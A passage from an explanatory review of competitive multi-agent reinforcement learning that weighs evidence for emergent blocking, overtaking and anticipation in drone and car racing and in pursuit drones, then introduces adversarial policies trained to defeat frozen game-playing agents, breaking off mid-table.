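Waiting doubled prediction accuracy but barely changed the number of saves, presumably because it left the goalkeeper too little time to reach the ball. The replacement estimator reached a similar accuracy and almost doubled the saves. The goalkeeper with a decoy made nearly as many saves, although it predicted the wrong side more than half the time. A goalkeeper's success rate and its prediction accuracy are therefore poor measures of each other.

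In every episode the researchers sampled, the best goalkeeper settled on a prediction only after the side of the shot was fixed, on average about 0.09 seconds later. It could therefore predict where the ball would go without having to predict a choice the kicker could still change.

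## Two-drone racing with a reward for getting ahead

In a race, unlike a penalty kick, neither competitor has the task of stopping the other. Blocking can still help a competitor win, as it can in Bansal's Run to Goal.

In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained pairs of simulated drones to race each other, then flew the policies on real 32-gram drones without further training. They report that fast flight, overtaking and blocking all emerged from a reward for getting ahead. The evidence that competition improved the racing is good, but the evidence for blocking is a single manoeuvre that may have another explanation.

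The drones race on two tracks. The lemniscate track is a figure of eight with five gates, one of which the drones cross twice per lap. The complex track has six gates. On either track, the researchers can add obstacles that force a drone to move away from the next gate before reaching it.

A policy receives its own drone's velocity and orientation, the corners of the next two gates, and the rival's position and velocity. It has no memory and doesn't receive the rival's tilt, which would give early warning of a turn because a quadcopter accelerates in the direction it leans.

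### What the drones earn

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Passing a gate while leading | +10 |
| Passing a gate while not leading | +5 |
| Completing a lap while leading | +50 |
| A crash that ends the drone's race | −2 |
| Each step in contact with something | −0.1 |
| Commanding fast rotation | A penalty that grows with the square of the commanded rate |

Both tracks have six gate crossings per lap. A drone that leads throughout therefore earns 6 × 10 + 50 = 110 per lap, before penalties, and one that trails throughout earns 30.

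This reward is much less sparse than Pasumarti and colleagues suggest when they call it a sparse reward for winning the race. On a five-second lap, a drone receives a reward about every 0.8 seconds, whereas Bansal's wrestlers eventually learned only from the result of the match. The 5 points for a gate also don't depend on the rival, so they work as a shaping reward for flying the course.

The reward has no term for blocking, overtaking or speed. A drone loses nothing when its rival passes a gate, so the game isn't zero-sum. Obstructing the rival increases a drone's reward only by keeping it in front, which earns 5 extra points per gate and 50 per lap. Blocking here would meet the middle standard for "without explicit design", like the footballing robot's interceptions.

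The usual reward in drone racing is for progress. If *d*ₜ is the distance to the centre of the next gate at time *t*, the drone receives

*r*ₜ = *d*ₜ₋₁ − *d*ₜ

at every step, so it earns reward for approaching the gate and loses reward for moving away. Suppose the gate is 4 metres away. Flying straight there earns 4 in total. Backing off by a metre to get around an obstacle costs 1 and then earns 5, which also comes to 4. The detour is therefore no worse in total, but the loss comes first and discounting shrinks the later gain. An untrained drone has a bigger problem. It pays for moving away immediately, and it gets the reward back only if it makes it around the obstacle, which at first it almost never does.

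The progress reward also discourages blocking. A leader that leaves its fastest line to get in the rival's way slows its own progress and gets no reward for the time the rival loses.

### Training with and without a rival

The researchers compared four training set-ups, training drones alone or in pairs, with either progress rewards or the researchers' own reward. The pairs with progress rewards also received an overtaking reward. At each step, this equalled the change in a drone's lead, as long as the two drones were within a set distance of each other. This rewards holding up a rival fairly directly, since a drone's lead grows whenever its rival slows down.

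In the first test, the drones trained alone flew without an opponent, making 50 three-lap runs on each version of each track. The table gives the average lap time and the share of runs completed.

| Track | Progress reward | Gate and lap reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lemniscate | 4.76 s, 100% | 5.29 s, 100% |
| Lemniscate with obstacles | No laps, 0% | 5.72 s, 98% |
| Complex | 5.68 s, 98% | 6.42 s, 94% |
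| Complex with obstacles | No laps, 0% | 10.08 s, 0% |

Drones trained with the progress reward were faster on open tracks but failed on tracks with obstacles. Drones trained with the gate and lap reward could fly one of the two obstacle tracks, but they were slow. This is probably because a drone with no rival is always in the lead, so it earns the full reward at any speed, and only discounting gives it an incentive to fly faster.

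The most informative comparison is between this solo drone and the drone trained in a pair on the same reward, because the main difference between the set-ups is the presence of a competitor. The researchers also kept only the better drone from each pair, which gave paired training a small advantage. The solo drone never finished three laps of the complex track with obstacles, while the drone trained in a pair could win races there. Pasumarti and colleagues conclude that competition leads drones to discover a wider range of behaviour. But competition also makes speed matter, since a slow drone loses half its gate rewards and all its lap bonuses, and this could explain much of the improvement without any tactics.

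The drone trained with a rival and the sparser reward won an average of 91.17% of its simulated races. It raced each of the other three drones 50 times on each of the four track versions. Some of its wins were easy because the opponent had never mastered the track. This happened in five of the twelve pairings of opponent and track, since both progress-trained drones failed on the two obstacle tracks and the solo drone with the sparser reward failed on the harder one. The wins over the solo progress-trained drone on the open tracks are more impressive, because that drone was at its best there and still lost all 50 races on the lemniscate track and 42 of 50 on the complex one.

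The weakest results came on the lemniscate track, where the win rate fell to 62% against the solo drone trained on the same reward and 66% against the pair-trained drone with progress and overtaking rewards. Neither rival was especially fast, but Pasumarti and colleagues say these races often went wrong because the other drone flew into theirs or flew erratically in ways their drone had not encountered in training.

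An earlier course project suggests why a rival that is also learning helps. In *Learning to Overtake in Drone Racing via Recurrent Reinforcement Learning*, Pasumarti (2025) trained a drone against a fixed opponent that could already race. Policies without memory never learned to overtake, and the best policy with memory held its lead after four of eight overtakes. Pasumarti thought the failing drones learned to trail because they had spent nearly all their training behind the opponent, and he suggested self-play as a remedy. In the later study, both drones began equally unskilled and policies without memory did learn to overtake, so memory was evidently less essential than Pasumarti had concluded.

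### Three races per pairing on real drones

The drone trained in competition lost less speed than the solo progress-trained drone when moved from simulation to the real lemniscate track. Its average speed differed by 0.43 metres per second, compared with 0.76 for the solo drone, and it crashed less often. It was the only one of the four drones to complete the real lemniscate track with obstacles. The researchers suspect that a rival's unpredictable behaviour during training works like the random disturbances that engineers add to simulators, but they left this question to future work.

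The race results are much less certain, because each pair of drones raced only three times. If two drones were evenly matched and no race ended in a draw, one of them would still win all three races a quarter of the time. On the complex track, the drone trained in competition won two races against the drone trained alone with a reward for progress, and the third race was a draw after a collision.

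### Flying faster against a live rival

Pasumarti and colleagues looked for tactics by comparing how their drone flew the complex track against a competitive opponent and against one that had crashed.

| Speed (metres per second) | Competitive rival | Crashed rival |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 9.9 | 8.7 |
| Average | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| At the final gate | 8.3 | 5.4 |

The researchers call this risk-averse behaviour, and it makes sense given the reward. Once the rival is out, the drone will collect the leader's rewards as long as it keeps flying, so its main remaining risk is crashing. In *Mastering the Art of the Game*, an article from NCSA, the supercomputing centre whose machines the team used, Loquercio also lists adjusting risk among the tactics the drones learned.

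The change in speed is decent evidence that the policy responds to the state of its rival, but this response requires no prediction, because the rival's position and velocity are enough to show that it has stopped. It is also unclear whether the drone slows down because the rival has crashed or because the rival is far behind. Racing it against a slow opponent that doesn't crash would distinguish between these explanations.

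### A block or a wide turn?

In the example of blocking, two real drones were racing toward a gate with the leader only slightly ahead. The leader entered on a wide line, forcing the follower further outside and into the gate frame. When its opponent had already crashed, the drone flew a visibly safer line. Pasumarti and colleagues interpret the wide line as the leader defending its position, and Loquercio describes it the same way to NCSA.

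A drone could also fly that line because it is going faster. Turning at speed *v* on a circle of radius *r* requires a sideways acceleration of *v*²/*r*, so at the limit of what the drone can manage, a faster turn has to be wider. In his course project, Pasumarti gives this as the reason to enter corners wide when overtaking. For the speeds above, a turn at 8.3 metres per second needs about 2.4 times the radius of one at 5.4 with the same sideways acceleration. The drone already flies faster when its rival is competitive, so it would probably fly wider lines too, even if it ignored where the rival was. Comparing races against a live rival with races against a crashed one therefore can't show whether the drone flies wide to block or because of its speed.

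This doubt hardly arises with a hand-designed controller. In *A Real-Time Game Theoretic Planner for Autonomous Two-Player Drone Racing*, Spica, Falanga and colleagues (2018) treat blocking and faking as part of the problem a racing drone has to solve, and their planner repeatedly calculates each drone's best response to the other. *Nonlinear receding-horizon differential game for drone racing along a three-dimensional path* (2025) goes further and explicitly builds blocking into the controller, with a term that depends on the opponent's predicted position and switches from avoiding the opponent to obstructing it when the drone is in front.

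Motor racing has a definition of blocking that can be applied to a learned policy. Motorsport Week (2024) reports that the American IndyCar series reworded its blocking rule so that officials may penalise a driver for "altering their line based on the actions of pursuing Competitors". Under this rule, a wide line that the leader would have flown anyway isn't a block, however much it hinders the pursuer.

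The same test would work for drones. Researchers could restart the race just before the wide turn, keep the leader's position and speed unchanged, and move the follower to the inside, to the outside, or a few metres back. The leader is blocking if it moves across to whichever side the follower tries, and just flying a racing line if its path stays the same. It would also suggest blocking if the line slowed the leader and it flew that line only when a rival was close enough to pass. Pasumarti and colleagues report neither test and don't say how often such manoeuvres occurred.

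The researchers drew their tactical examples from self-play, so the follower had also learned from this kind of racing, but it still flew into the gate frame. If the leader's move was a learned tactic, the follower had not learned to anticipate it or to give way in time.

### Crashing against a weak rival

On the real lemniscate track, the competition-trained drone drew all three of its races against the pair-trained drone with progress and overtaking rewards, meaning that both drones crashed each time. Yet its opponent was the weakest of the four drones in the real world and consistently lost to the other two. The competition-trained drone crashed twice while it had a clear lead and once at the start, as both drones rushed for the central gate.

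Three races is a small sample, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the result. If the simulated win rate of 66% had held in these races, the probability of winning none of them would have been about 4%.

Pasumarti and colleagues explain that the weaker drone adapted poorly to the real world and behaved in ways their policy had never encountered. The two crashes by the leading drone fit this explanation. The rival's position and velocity feed into the same network that controls the leader's flight, so unfamiliar values can disturb its flying even when the rival is behind and poses no threat. Crashed opponents, by contrast, were probably common in training. Replaying the flights in simulation with ordinary values for the rival's position and velocity would show whether the unfamiliar values caused the crashes.

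The training method makes this weakness more likely. Each drone trained only against the newest version of the other. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found similar overfitting to familiar partners in simulated four-drone races. Pasumarti and colleagues acknowledge that dependence on another agent makes it hard to predict how a policy will perform against new opponents. They expect that adapting during the race and varying the training more would help, but they tested neither.

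### Overtaking in small cars

Drivers can learn to pass opponents without a reward for getting ahead. In *Accelerating Real-World Overtaking in F1TENTH Racing Employing Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Steiner, van der Spuy and colleagues (2025) trained a one-tenth-scale racing car against four simulated rivals that followed a fixed rule of steering toward the widest gap ahead. The trained car earned a reward for progress along the track. The reward was reduced when the car came too close to a wall or another car or steered too sharply, and the car lost 25 points for a collision. Steiner and colleagues had tried a bonus for overtaking, but they removed it because cars trained with it drove badly when no car was directly in front.

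On a real track, the car trained among rivals passed its opponent in 87% of attempts, compared with 56% for a car that had trained alone. The car that trained alone mostly got past when its opponent happened to take a different line. The car trained among rivals would leave its usual line to go around, and it also passed two kinds of learned opponent that it had never trained against.

Unlike the drones, the car did learn to overtake with a progress reward, but its task was easier. The opponents in the real tests could go at most half as fast as the learner, and none of them tried to block. Opponents with learned policies also helped by moving to avoid a collision. The car had no memory and observed only its own speed, its steering and ten distance readings, so it couldn't tell a moving car from a stationary obstacle from a single observation. Its overtaking is better described as skilful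 avoidance than as anticipation.

### Cutting off an evading drone

Getting in the opponent's way is nearly the whole task in pursuit, unlike in racing. In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin and Bronz (2026) trained three simulated drones carrying nets to catch a fourth that was learning to escape. All the pursuers earn 10 points for a catch and lose 0.04 for each step before it, plus a small penalty for distance from the target. They also lose 30 for crashing or leaving the arena. No term rewards surrounding the target or cutting off its escape. Neither side earns anything when the other crashes, whereas in the two-drone race a rival's crash secures the lead. Gavin and Bronz left out such a reward to discourage tactics that merely force a crash.

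Each side played half its training games against the newest opponent and half against a pool weighted toward the hardest ones, much as AlphaStar did. The table compares these pursuers with others that had the same controls but trained against different opponents. Each figure is the percentage of 10,000 simulated games in which the pursuers caught the evader within ten seconds without crashing.

| Pursuers' training opponents | Scripted evader | Evader trained against newest pursuers only | Evader trained with a pool |
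|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted evader | 65.2 | 23.0 | 3.5 |
| Newest evader only | 69.3 | 50.9 | 22.5 |
| Opponent pool | 88.1 | 93.3 | 88.4 |

The pool-trained pursuers did about as well against two unfamiliar evaders as against the kind they had trained with. The pursuers that had trained only against the scripted evader failed much as the racing drone did, with 84% of their games against the pool-trained evader ending in a pursuer's crash. Training against varied opponents seems to have taught the pursuers both to catch an evader and to stay in control when it did something new.

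The claims about tactics are based on a few plotted flights. In one, the pursuers spread out, pushed the evader toward the edge of its permitted area and closed in. Gavin and Bronz describe this as blocking the evader's escape routes and anticipating that it won't cross the boundary. More often, one pursuer rushed in while the other two hung back for a second attempt, and the pursuers seldom encircled the evader.

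In that example, the evader had at first learned to hug the arena walls because the pursuers avoided them. The designers then penalised it for crossing the boundary of a smaller central zone, and the pursuers learned to exploit its tendency to stay inside. They could rely on this tendency in every game without predicting anything about the particular evader, but a real intruder could fly straight out.

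## Racing against several opponents and against people

In a two-drone race, a drone that gets clear of its rival can fly the rest of the course almost as if it were alone. With several opponents, it may have to try to overtake one while defending against another. Human opponents add difficulty because they make mistakes that a copy of the agent wouldn't, and they expect others to respect the customs of the sport.

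Gran Turismo Sophy, or GT Sophy, raced against several opponents, including people, in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, report that it beat a team of four leading players and could pass and block. But the designers supplied some of its tactics through the reward, the practice sessions and the choice of opponents.

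### A reward for gaining ground

GT Sophy adjusts its steering and its acceleration or braking ten times a second. It receives a map of roughly the next six seconds of track, along with the position, velocity and acceleration of nearby cars, including those behind it. Its main reward is for progress along the track, with penalties for leaving the course or hitting a wall.

When rewarded for progress alone, the agent learned to follow a fast opponent instead of racing it, because it could collect large rewards without risking a collision. Wurman and colleagues therefore added a passing reward. The agent earns reward for each metre it gains on any opponent between 20 metres behind it and 40 metres ahead, and loses reward for each metre such an opponent gains on it.

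Because the agent is penalised for losing ground, blocking can increase its reward immediately. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo 7* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) reused the passing reward for a later agent and gave a metre gained on an opponent three times the weight of a metre of progress. Suppose a leading car covers 50 metres in a second on its normal line, while a pursuer just behind it covers 53. With those weights, the leader earns 50 − 3 × 3 = 41. If the leader instead moves across and holds both cars to 48 metres, it makes two metres less progress but earns 48.

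Wurman and colleagues write that the penalty for losing ground encouraged defensive play. The reward directly favours holding a pursuer back, but no reward term specifies where to put the car, so the way GT Sophy blocks can still be emergent.

### Collisions and etiquette

In organised races, human judges called stewards decide who was at fault in a collision, and their decisions depend heavily on context. The agent receives a signal that two cars have touched, but the signal doesn't indicate who was at fault. Wurman and colleagues tried to write rules that assigned blame, but as they made the rules more accurate, stewards and test drivers found the resulting agents much too aggressive.

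GT Sophy's designers settled for penalising every collision regardless of fault, with an extra penalty for hitting a car from behind that grew with the square of the speed difference. On the very fast Circuit de la Sarthe, raising the general penalty made the agent timid, so they instead added a penalty for certain kinds of contact, such as sideswiping a car on a straight. Agents trained without parts of these penalties were notably more aggressive, so the designers largely determined through these penalties how roughly GT Sophy defends its position.

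Etiquette also affected the choice of training opponents. If a human brakes for a corner slightly earlier than expected, an agent that has raced only against copies of itself may run into the back of the car and be penalized for the human's imprecision. This can't happen in chess or Go. Wurman and colleagues therefore used a mix of training opponents: agents from earlier experiments and the game's slower built-in drivers. An agent trained only against the built-in drivers became too aggressive, while one trained against an aggressive opponent became less competitive.

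### Practising rare situations

An agent can learn some tactics only if its opponent happens to cooperate. In a slingshot pass, a car follows closely behind another down a long straight to reduce air resistance, then pulls out and uses its extra speed to pass. The opportunity may arise a few times in a race or not at all. If the car in front always keeps to the right, the agent will learn to pass only on the left, and a human can block it by driving on the left. Wurman and colleagues call this the exposure problem. Littman had recognised a similar flaw in his grid soccer training.

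A retired competitive driver helped the researchers identify situations likely to decide a race on each track. GT Sophy practised varied versions of these throughout training, alongside ordinary driving with up to seven opponents nearby. In practice for the slingshot pass, simple controllers kept some opponents on a particular line. The designers chose the pass as worth learning and gave the agent many chances to try it, but they didn't script it.

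The agent's ability to use the slipstream still fluctuated during training, so a saved version could be worse at it than an earlier one. A committee chose which versions would race, based on test races, skill tests and test drivers' opinions. Human judgement therefore helped select the tactics that spectators saw.

### Two matches against leading players

In July 2021, four GT Sophy cars competed against four top Japanese players over three races, and the humans won 86 points to 70. The researchers then enlarged the network, adjusted the inputs and rewards, and improved the training opponents. In October, GT Sophy won the rematch 104–52.

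The July defeat shows that winning a race takes more than speed, because at the same event GT Sophy won time trials against three other leading drivers on all three tracks. The October victory is harder to interpret because the researchers had changed so much at once. In those races, the human drivers couldn't catch a GT Sophy car once it had a small lead, so it had little need to block them.

The evidence for passing is better than the evidence for blocking. In one corner in July, two GT Sophy cars took different lines to pass two humans who were trying to protect the inside. Wurman and colleagues compared these lines with the one the leading GT Sophy car took through the corner alone, and the comparison showed that the agent adapted to traffic. They also counted passes around Sarthe in 100 races between two versions of GT Sophy. They reported seeing GT Sophy block and disturb the airflow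 behind it to hinder a following car, but they didn't count how often it did either.

GT Sophy's mistakes suggest that its anticipation is limited. It takes the first chance to pass on a straight, which sometimes leaves the opponent enough road to use the slipstream and pass back. It also tries hard to pass a car that is about to serve a penalty, whereas an experienced driver might wait for that car to slow down.

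Both mistakes may have simple causes. The inputs Wurman and colleagues list include nothing about an opponent's penalties, so the agent had no direct way to learn to wait. The discount factor of 0.9896 per step makes a metre gained ten seconds from now worth about 35% as much as one gained immediately, which favours passing early.

### Racing from a camera

GT Sophy received exact information that a real car's sensors couldn't provide. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (Vasco, Seno and colleagues, 2024) replaced this information with camera images and measurements from the car, and its agent beat the best human drivers in time trials. Lee and colleagues then trained a camera-based agent to race against other cars in Gran Turismo 7, though the agent's critic still received exact information during training.

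The agent started last of 20 cars and had four laps to pass 19 built-in drivers. An expert player and a former world champion each attempted the same task three times per track. On two of the three tracks, the agent finished with a larger lead than either person. At Sarthe, it did better than the expert and most of the champion's attempts, but spent longer than the champion in contact with other cars. The agent never raced against either person, so the results compare how well each handled the built-in drivers. The agent had trained against the same kind of driver, though in cars with varied engine power and weight.

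When the researchers removed the agent's memory, it couldn't overtake anyone. A single image doesn't show how fast another car is moving, and other cars often leave the frame.

The camera also limits how well the agent can defend. The camera faces forward, and the researchers masked the rear-view mirror, so the agent can't see cars behind it. It may remember a car it has just passed, but it can't see that car move left or right and respond. The passing reward still penalises the agent for losing ground, which gives it a reason to defend.

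### What a third racer changes

Theoretical guarantees are weaker in a race with three or more competitors. Suppose three racers reach an obstacle, and each must go left or right. A racer alone on its side gains 2 metres, while two racers that share a side get in each other's way and lose 1 metre each. If all three choose the same side, nobody gains or loses, so the gains and losses add up to zero in every case.

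If all three toss a coin, each breaks even on average, and this is a Nash equilibrium. If B always goes left and C always goes right, A must share a side with one of them and loses 1 metre every time. If A keeps tossing a coin, B and C each gain half a metre on average, and this is an equilibrium too. A uses the same strategy in both equilibria, but it breaks even on average in one and always loses in the other.

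This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game. In the shooting game, a defender who covers each side half the time concedes 0.55 goals per shot whatever the attacker does. With three players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees the equilibrium result. Exploitability is also harder to define, because there may be no single equilibrium value to measure against. Geles and colleagues draw a similar contrast between two-player poker, where equilibrium play gives strong worst-case guarantees, and six-player poker, where researchers needed different methods.

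B and C don't have to conspire against A. They could simply have learned complementary habits by training together.

A third racer makes blocking less reliable. In a duel, a leader that loses time by blocking stays ahead if its pursuer loses as much. With another racer close behind, the same block may let that racer pass them both. *SGTP* (2026) includes a simulated three-car race in which one car has a blocker ahead and a challenger behind. The cars use a planner that calculates their responses to one another, rather than a learned policy.

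### Four drones and a league of opponents

Geles and colleagues trained drones for races with four competitors, then flew them on a real 75-metre course with seven gates. Each 220-gram drone receives the relative positions and velocities of all its rivals. Its network also has memory, so it could in principle adapt to a rival's behaviour during a race.

The learner trains against its own past versions 75% of the time, and recent versions are more likely to be chosen. The rest of the time, its opponents come from a fixed league of 20 policies. Four of these trained alone to fly fast laps and receive no information about other drones. The other sixteen are stored versions of four drones that trained together, each with its own network. Unlike AlphaStar's league, this one has no exploiters, which are opponents trained specifically to find the learner's weaknesses.

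The training also has a curriculum. At first, the learner can't see its opponents or collide with them, and the gates are twice their normal size. Later, the opponents become visible and solid, and the gates shrink. The share of training flights that begin at the start line rises from 5% to 95%. The drones learn to fly before they learn to race, much as Liu's football players practised movement and ball skills before they played against others.

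| Event | Reward or penalty |
|---|---|
| Getting closer to the next gate | 1 per metre |
| Race position | 0.01 per step for first of four, falling to 0.0025 for last |
| Coming within 20 cm of another drone | A penalty that rises steeply to more than 1 per step at 10 cm |
| Rotating quickly | A small penalty that grows with the rate of rotation |
| Crashing into another drone or a wall | A penalty of at least 1, larger at higher speeds |

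This reward gives drones very little reason to block. One place in the order is worth 0.0025 per step, and the discount factor is 0.985, so holding that place forever is worth 0.0025/(1 − 0.985), or about 0.17. A drone earns the same amount by flying 17 centimetres, so a block that loses more progress than that isn't worthwhile.

At an average speed of 15 metres per second and 50 decisions per second, a drone earns 0.3 per step for progress. A drone that crashes loses about 0.3/0.015 = 20 in future reward, which is 120 times the value of a place. The reward therefore favours fast, careful flying much more than obstruction.

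Geles and colleagues say that the drones learned anticipatory behaviours "without explicit programming". Nobody scripted the manoeuvres, but the reward function directly penalised proximity and collisions, so avoiding another drone is not an emergent tactic.

Their experiment on *downwash*, the air a drone's propellers push downward, is stronger evidence of a response that no reward term describes. Two drones flew in circles, one half a metre above the other. The lower drone could observe the upper one, and its reward favoured a steady speed. After training with simulated downwash, the lower drone sped up and moved ahead of the disturbed air. Without this training, it stayed close to the upper drone or fell behind. Experience of downwash therefore changed its behaviour, though it could have been reacting to the upper drone's current position without predicting where it would go.

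### Crashes with familiar and unfamiliar rivals

Geles and colleagues compared training methods in 64,000 simulated races between four drones. They selected four versions from each method, formed 1,000 line-ups and raced each line-up from 64 sets of starting positions. They also raced each policy against copies of itself. The table covers the four main methods.

| Training method | Average lap in mixed races | Four copies racing one another |
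|---|---|---|
| Alone, with no information about rivals | 4.93 s | 85% chance of a collision at the first gate |
| Four drones learning together | 5.02 s | About 60% of the race completed |
| Own past versions | 5.06 s | About 90% completed |
| Own past versions and the league | 4.96 s | About 90% completed |

In the mixed races, the league-trained drones completed more of the course than drones trained by any other method, and their laps were almost as fast as those of drones trained alone. The test favoured them somewhat, because it included drones trained alone and drones trained together, both of which had been in the league. Drones trained only against their own past versions had met neither kind.

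The drones trained alone usually crashed before the end but still took the largest share of first places. Speed evidently helped them win more than awareness of rivals would have. Geles and colleagues accept that these drones might be the better choice if only winning matters.

The drones that trained together had learned complementary habits, like B and C at the obstacle. Each took a different line through the course, so they almost never collided. When a drone raced against copies of itself, which took the same line, it had to avoid rivals in places where it had seldom met them, and completion fell to about 60%. A low crash rate among training partners is therefore weak evidence that drones can avoid one another in general.

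The study's main safety figures also come from the races with one to eight copies. Across all these races, the average crash rate was 23.30% for league-trained drones and 77.99% for drones trained alone. Drones trained alone couldn't detect their rivals, so the gap combines the effects of receiving that information and learning to use it, and doesn't isolate the benefit of the league. Drones trained against their own past versions are a fairer comparison. They did about as well as league-trained drones with four copies but worse in larger races. With eight competitors, league-trained drones still completed 56% of the course, although neither group had trained with more than four.

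### Races against one champion

The human opponent was Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss drone racing champion. He flew five races against one league-trained drone and four races against three. Each race was three laps, and the table gives the average share of the race that each side completed.

| Race | League-trained drones | Schaepper |
|---|---|---|
| One drone against Schaepper | 100% | 53.33% |
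| Three drones against Schaepper | 91.67% | 58.33% |

Schaepper finished behind all the drones in every race but one, in which two drones collided and he came second. He touched a drone once in the one-on-one races and never in the larger ones. These results suggest that the drones could race safely near him, but nine races against one pilot can't show how they would do against people in general.

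Schaepper also had much less information. Drone pilots fly using video streamed from an onboard camera (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023, *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*), so he couldn't watch a rival behind him, while the autonomous drones received the position and velocity of every competitor from motion capture. GT Sophy had a similar advantage over human drivers, who had to use mirrors or look around to find the cars behind them.

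In time trials, Schaepper's best time for three laps was 1.04 seconds slower than the drones' best, and his best first lap was already 1.09 seconds slower than theirs. The drones began from a hover, while he preferred to take off from a stand. In the races, he usually ended up chasing, and he said that falling behind early forces human pilots to take more risks.

Geles and colleagues conclude that human pilots take more risks under competitive pressure and that their own learned policies don't. But the drones seldom had to chase Schaepper, so these races provide little evidence of how they would behave behind a human. Learned policies also don't always keep their risk constant. The drone trained by Pasumarti and colleagues flew faster when its rival was still flying than after the rival had crashed. This may be because its reward depended heavily on who was leading, whereas the four-drone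 reward puts little weight on race position.

### What the value maps show

To investigate anticipation, Geles and colleagues examined the critic's reward predictions during an overtaking manoeuvre from a real race. They kept the rivals' positions fixed, moved the learner's drone to different places, and mapped the predicted reward at each one. It was low close to the rivals and also ahead of them, along the paths they were about to take.

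This shows that the critic's estimates reflected where rivals would soon be. The drone's overtake is consistent with its policy having learned to anticipate this too. But a rival's current position and velocity are enough to predict its path for a short time, so the map doesn't show that the network predicted a rival's decision. A better test would use two rivals with the same position and velocity but different habits, and check whether the drone learned from earlier in the race which way each would turn.

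The map also shows no evidence of blocking. To block a rival, a drone has to be in its path, but the critic gave low values to positions just ahead of rivals because a collision was likely there. Haarnoja's value maps for robot football, by contrast, had ridges of high value where the agent could block a shot. The drone map covers only one overtake, so blocking positions might have high values in other situations.

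### Was blocking measured?

Geles and colleagues write in their introduction that the drones learned to block opponents. They report lap times, completion rates, crashes, finishing positions and an example of overtaking, but no count or test of blocking, so the claim has much less support than their results on avoidance. The small reward for holding a place is another reason to doubt it.

Making the reward depend more on winning might produce more blocking, but designers may not want that. In *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1*, Fieni, Wüthrich and colleagues (2026) trained agents to manage energy and choose when simulated cars should stop for new tyres. They rejected a reward based only on winning, partly because it led agents to concentrate on interfering with each other. They instead rewarded agents for the size of their lead throughout the race, with a bonus for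 finishing first.

The Formula 1 agents responded to their rivals. The best one always made two tyre stops but timed them differently depending on its opponent, even though it started every race in the same position. Against one opponent, it stopped three laps earlier and used its fresh tyres to get ahead, a tactic known as an undercut. Each race had only two cars, and the researchers didn't test whether the agent predicted when its opponent would stop.

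Researchers can measure blocking by how much it delays the pursuer. *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Guided Model Predictive Control for Preventing Overtakes in Autonomous Racing* (2026) describes a simulated car designed to prevent overtaking. The car delayed its opponent by a total of 5.8 seconds compared with a car that didn't respond to the opponent. The test used one track and a purpose-built blocker, so it doesn't show whether blocking would emerge from a general racing reward. Researchers could make the same comparison for the four-drone policies by timing a pursuer behind a normal leader and then behind one that receives no information about the pursuer.

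## Opponents trained to defeat strong agents

The drones that raced Schaepper had trained against many kinds of rival, but none of those rivals had trained specifically to exploit the drones' weaknesses. Littman trained challengers to exploit his grid soccer players, and two of the four players never won a game against them. Researchers have since trained similar attackers against much more capable agents, including Bansal's humanoids and a Go program far stronger than any human. Many of these attackers won most of their games, although they played very badly by ordinary standards.

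### Turning the victim into part of the environment

An *adversarial policy* is an opponent trained specifically to defeat one fixed agent, known as the victim. The victim stops learning before the attack begins, so it always responds to the same situation with the same probabilities. Suppose that in state *s* it chooses action *b* with probability π_v(*b* | *s*). If the attacker chooses action *a*, the probability that the next state is *s*′ is

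*T*_v(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) = Σ_b π_v(*b* | *s*) *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, *b*)

where *T* is the game's own transition function. The victim's choices now affect the attacker only as odds, like the bounce of a ball. The attacker therefore faces a Markov decision process, which ordinary reinforcement learning can handle. It doesn't need to know the probabilities, because it can learn from experience which actions pay off.

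In the shooting game, a frozen defender that covers left 70% of the time concedes 0.41 goals per left shot and 0.65 per right shot. An attacker that tries both sides will learn to shoot right and score more than the equilibrium value of 0.55, but this strategy may not help against other defenders.

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) used this method on the agents that Bansal and colleagues had released. The attacker could play unlimited games against its victim but had no access to the victim's network. Its only reward came at the end of a game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw. It trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the 680 million to 1.36 billion used to train the victims. Training one attacker took about eight hours on four processor cores.

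### A blocker that wins by falling over

In You Shall Not Pass, the ordinary blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games, while the attacker stopped it in 86% without ever standing up. The attacker dropped to the floor in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. The runner's network receives the positions of its opponent's joints, so the attacker can change part of the runner's input by moving its own limbs.

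Gleave and colleagues also tested a limp body and one that moved at random, and each stopped the runner in less than 1% of games, so an unfamiliar opponent wasn't enough to make the runner fall. The attacker had found particular poses that disrupted the runner. Under Bansal's rules, a blocker that stopped the runner but had fallen over earned nothing, so the runner's training opponents had little incentive to try tactics from the floor. This may help explain why the runner was unprepared for the attacker's poses.

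The attack worked less well in other games. In Kick and Defend, an attacking goalkeeper that never stood up still beat the median kicker more often than the ordinary goalkeepers did. However, the limp and random goalkeepers won 30% to 50% of their games, so these kickers often failed even when the goalkeeper wasn't trying to stop them. In sumo, an agent that falls loses immediately, and the attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games. Against the other two, the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than ordinary opponents did.

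Attackers also did poorly against sumo ants. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the attacker controlling fewer joint positions in its victim's input, 15 for an ant compared with 24 for a humanoid. But ants may just be harder to topple because they have four legs. *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found a comparable weakness in a task with few inputs. A simulated human learned to loiter near a corner, which made a trained robot freeze on its way to a box for the rest of the episode. The robot had trained only with a human who moved at random, so it was probably an easier victim than Bansal's agents.

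### Hiding the attacker from its victim

To check that the blocker was winning by influencing what the runner observed, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's information about the blocker with fixed values typical of the start of a game. This *masked* runner couldn't detect anything the blocker did. The table gives the percentage of games the blocker won.

| Blocker | Against the normal runner | Against the masked runner |
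|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blocker | 47% | 78% |
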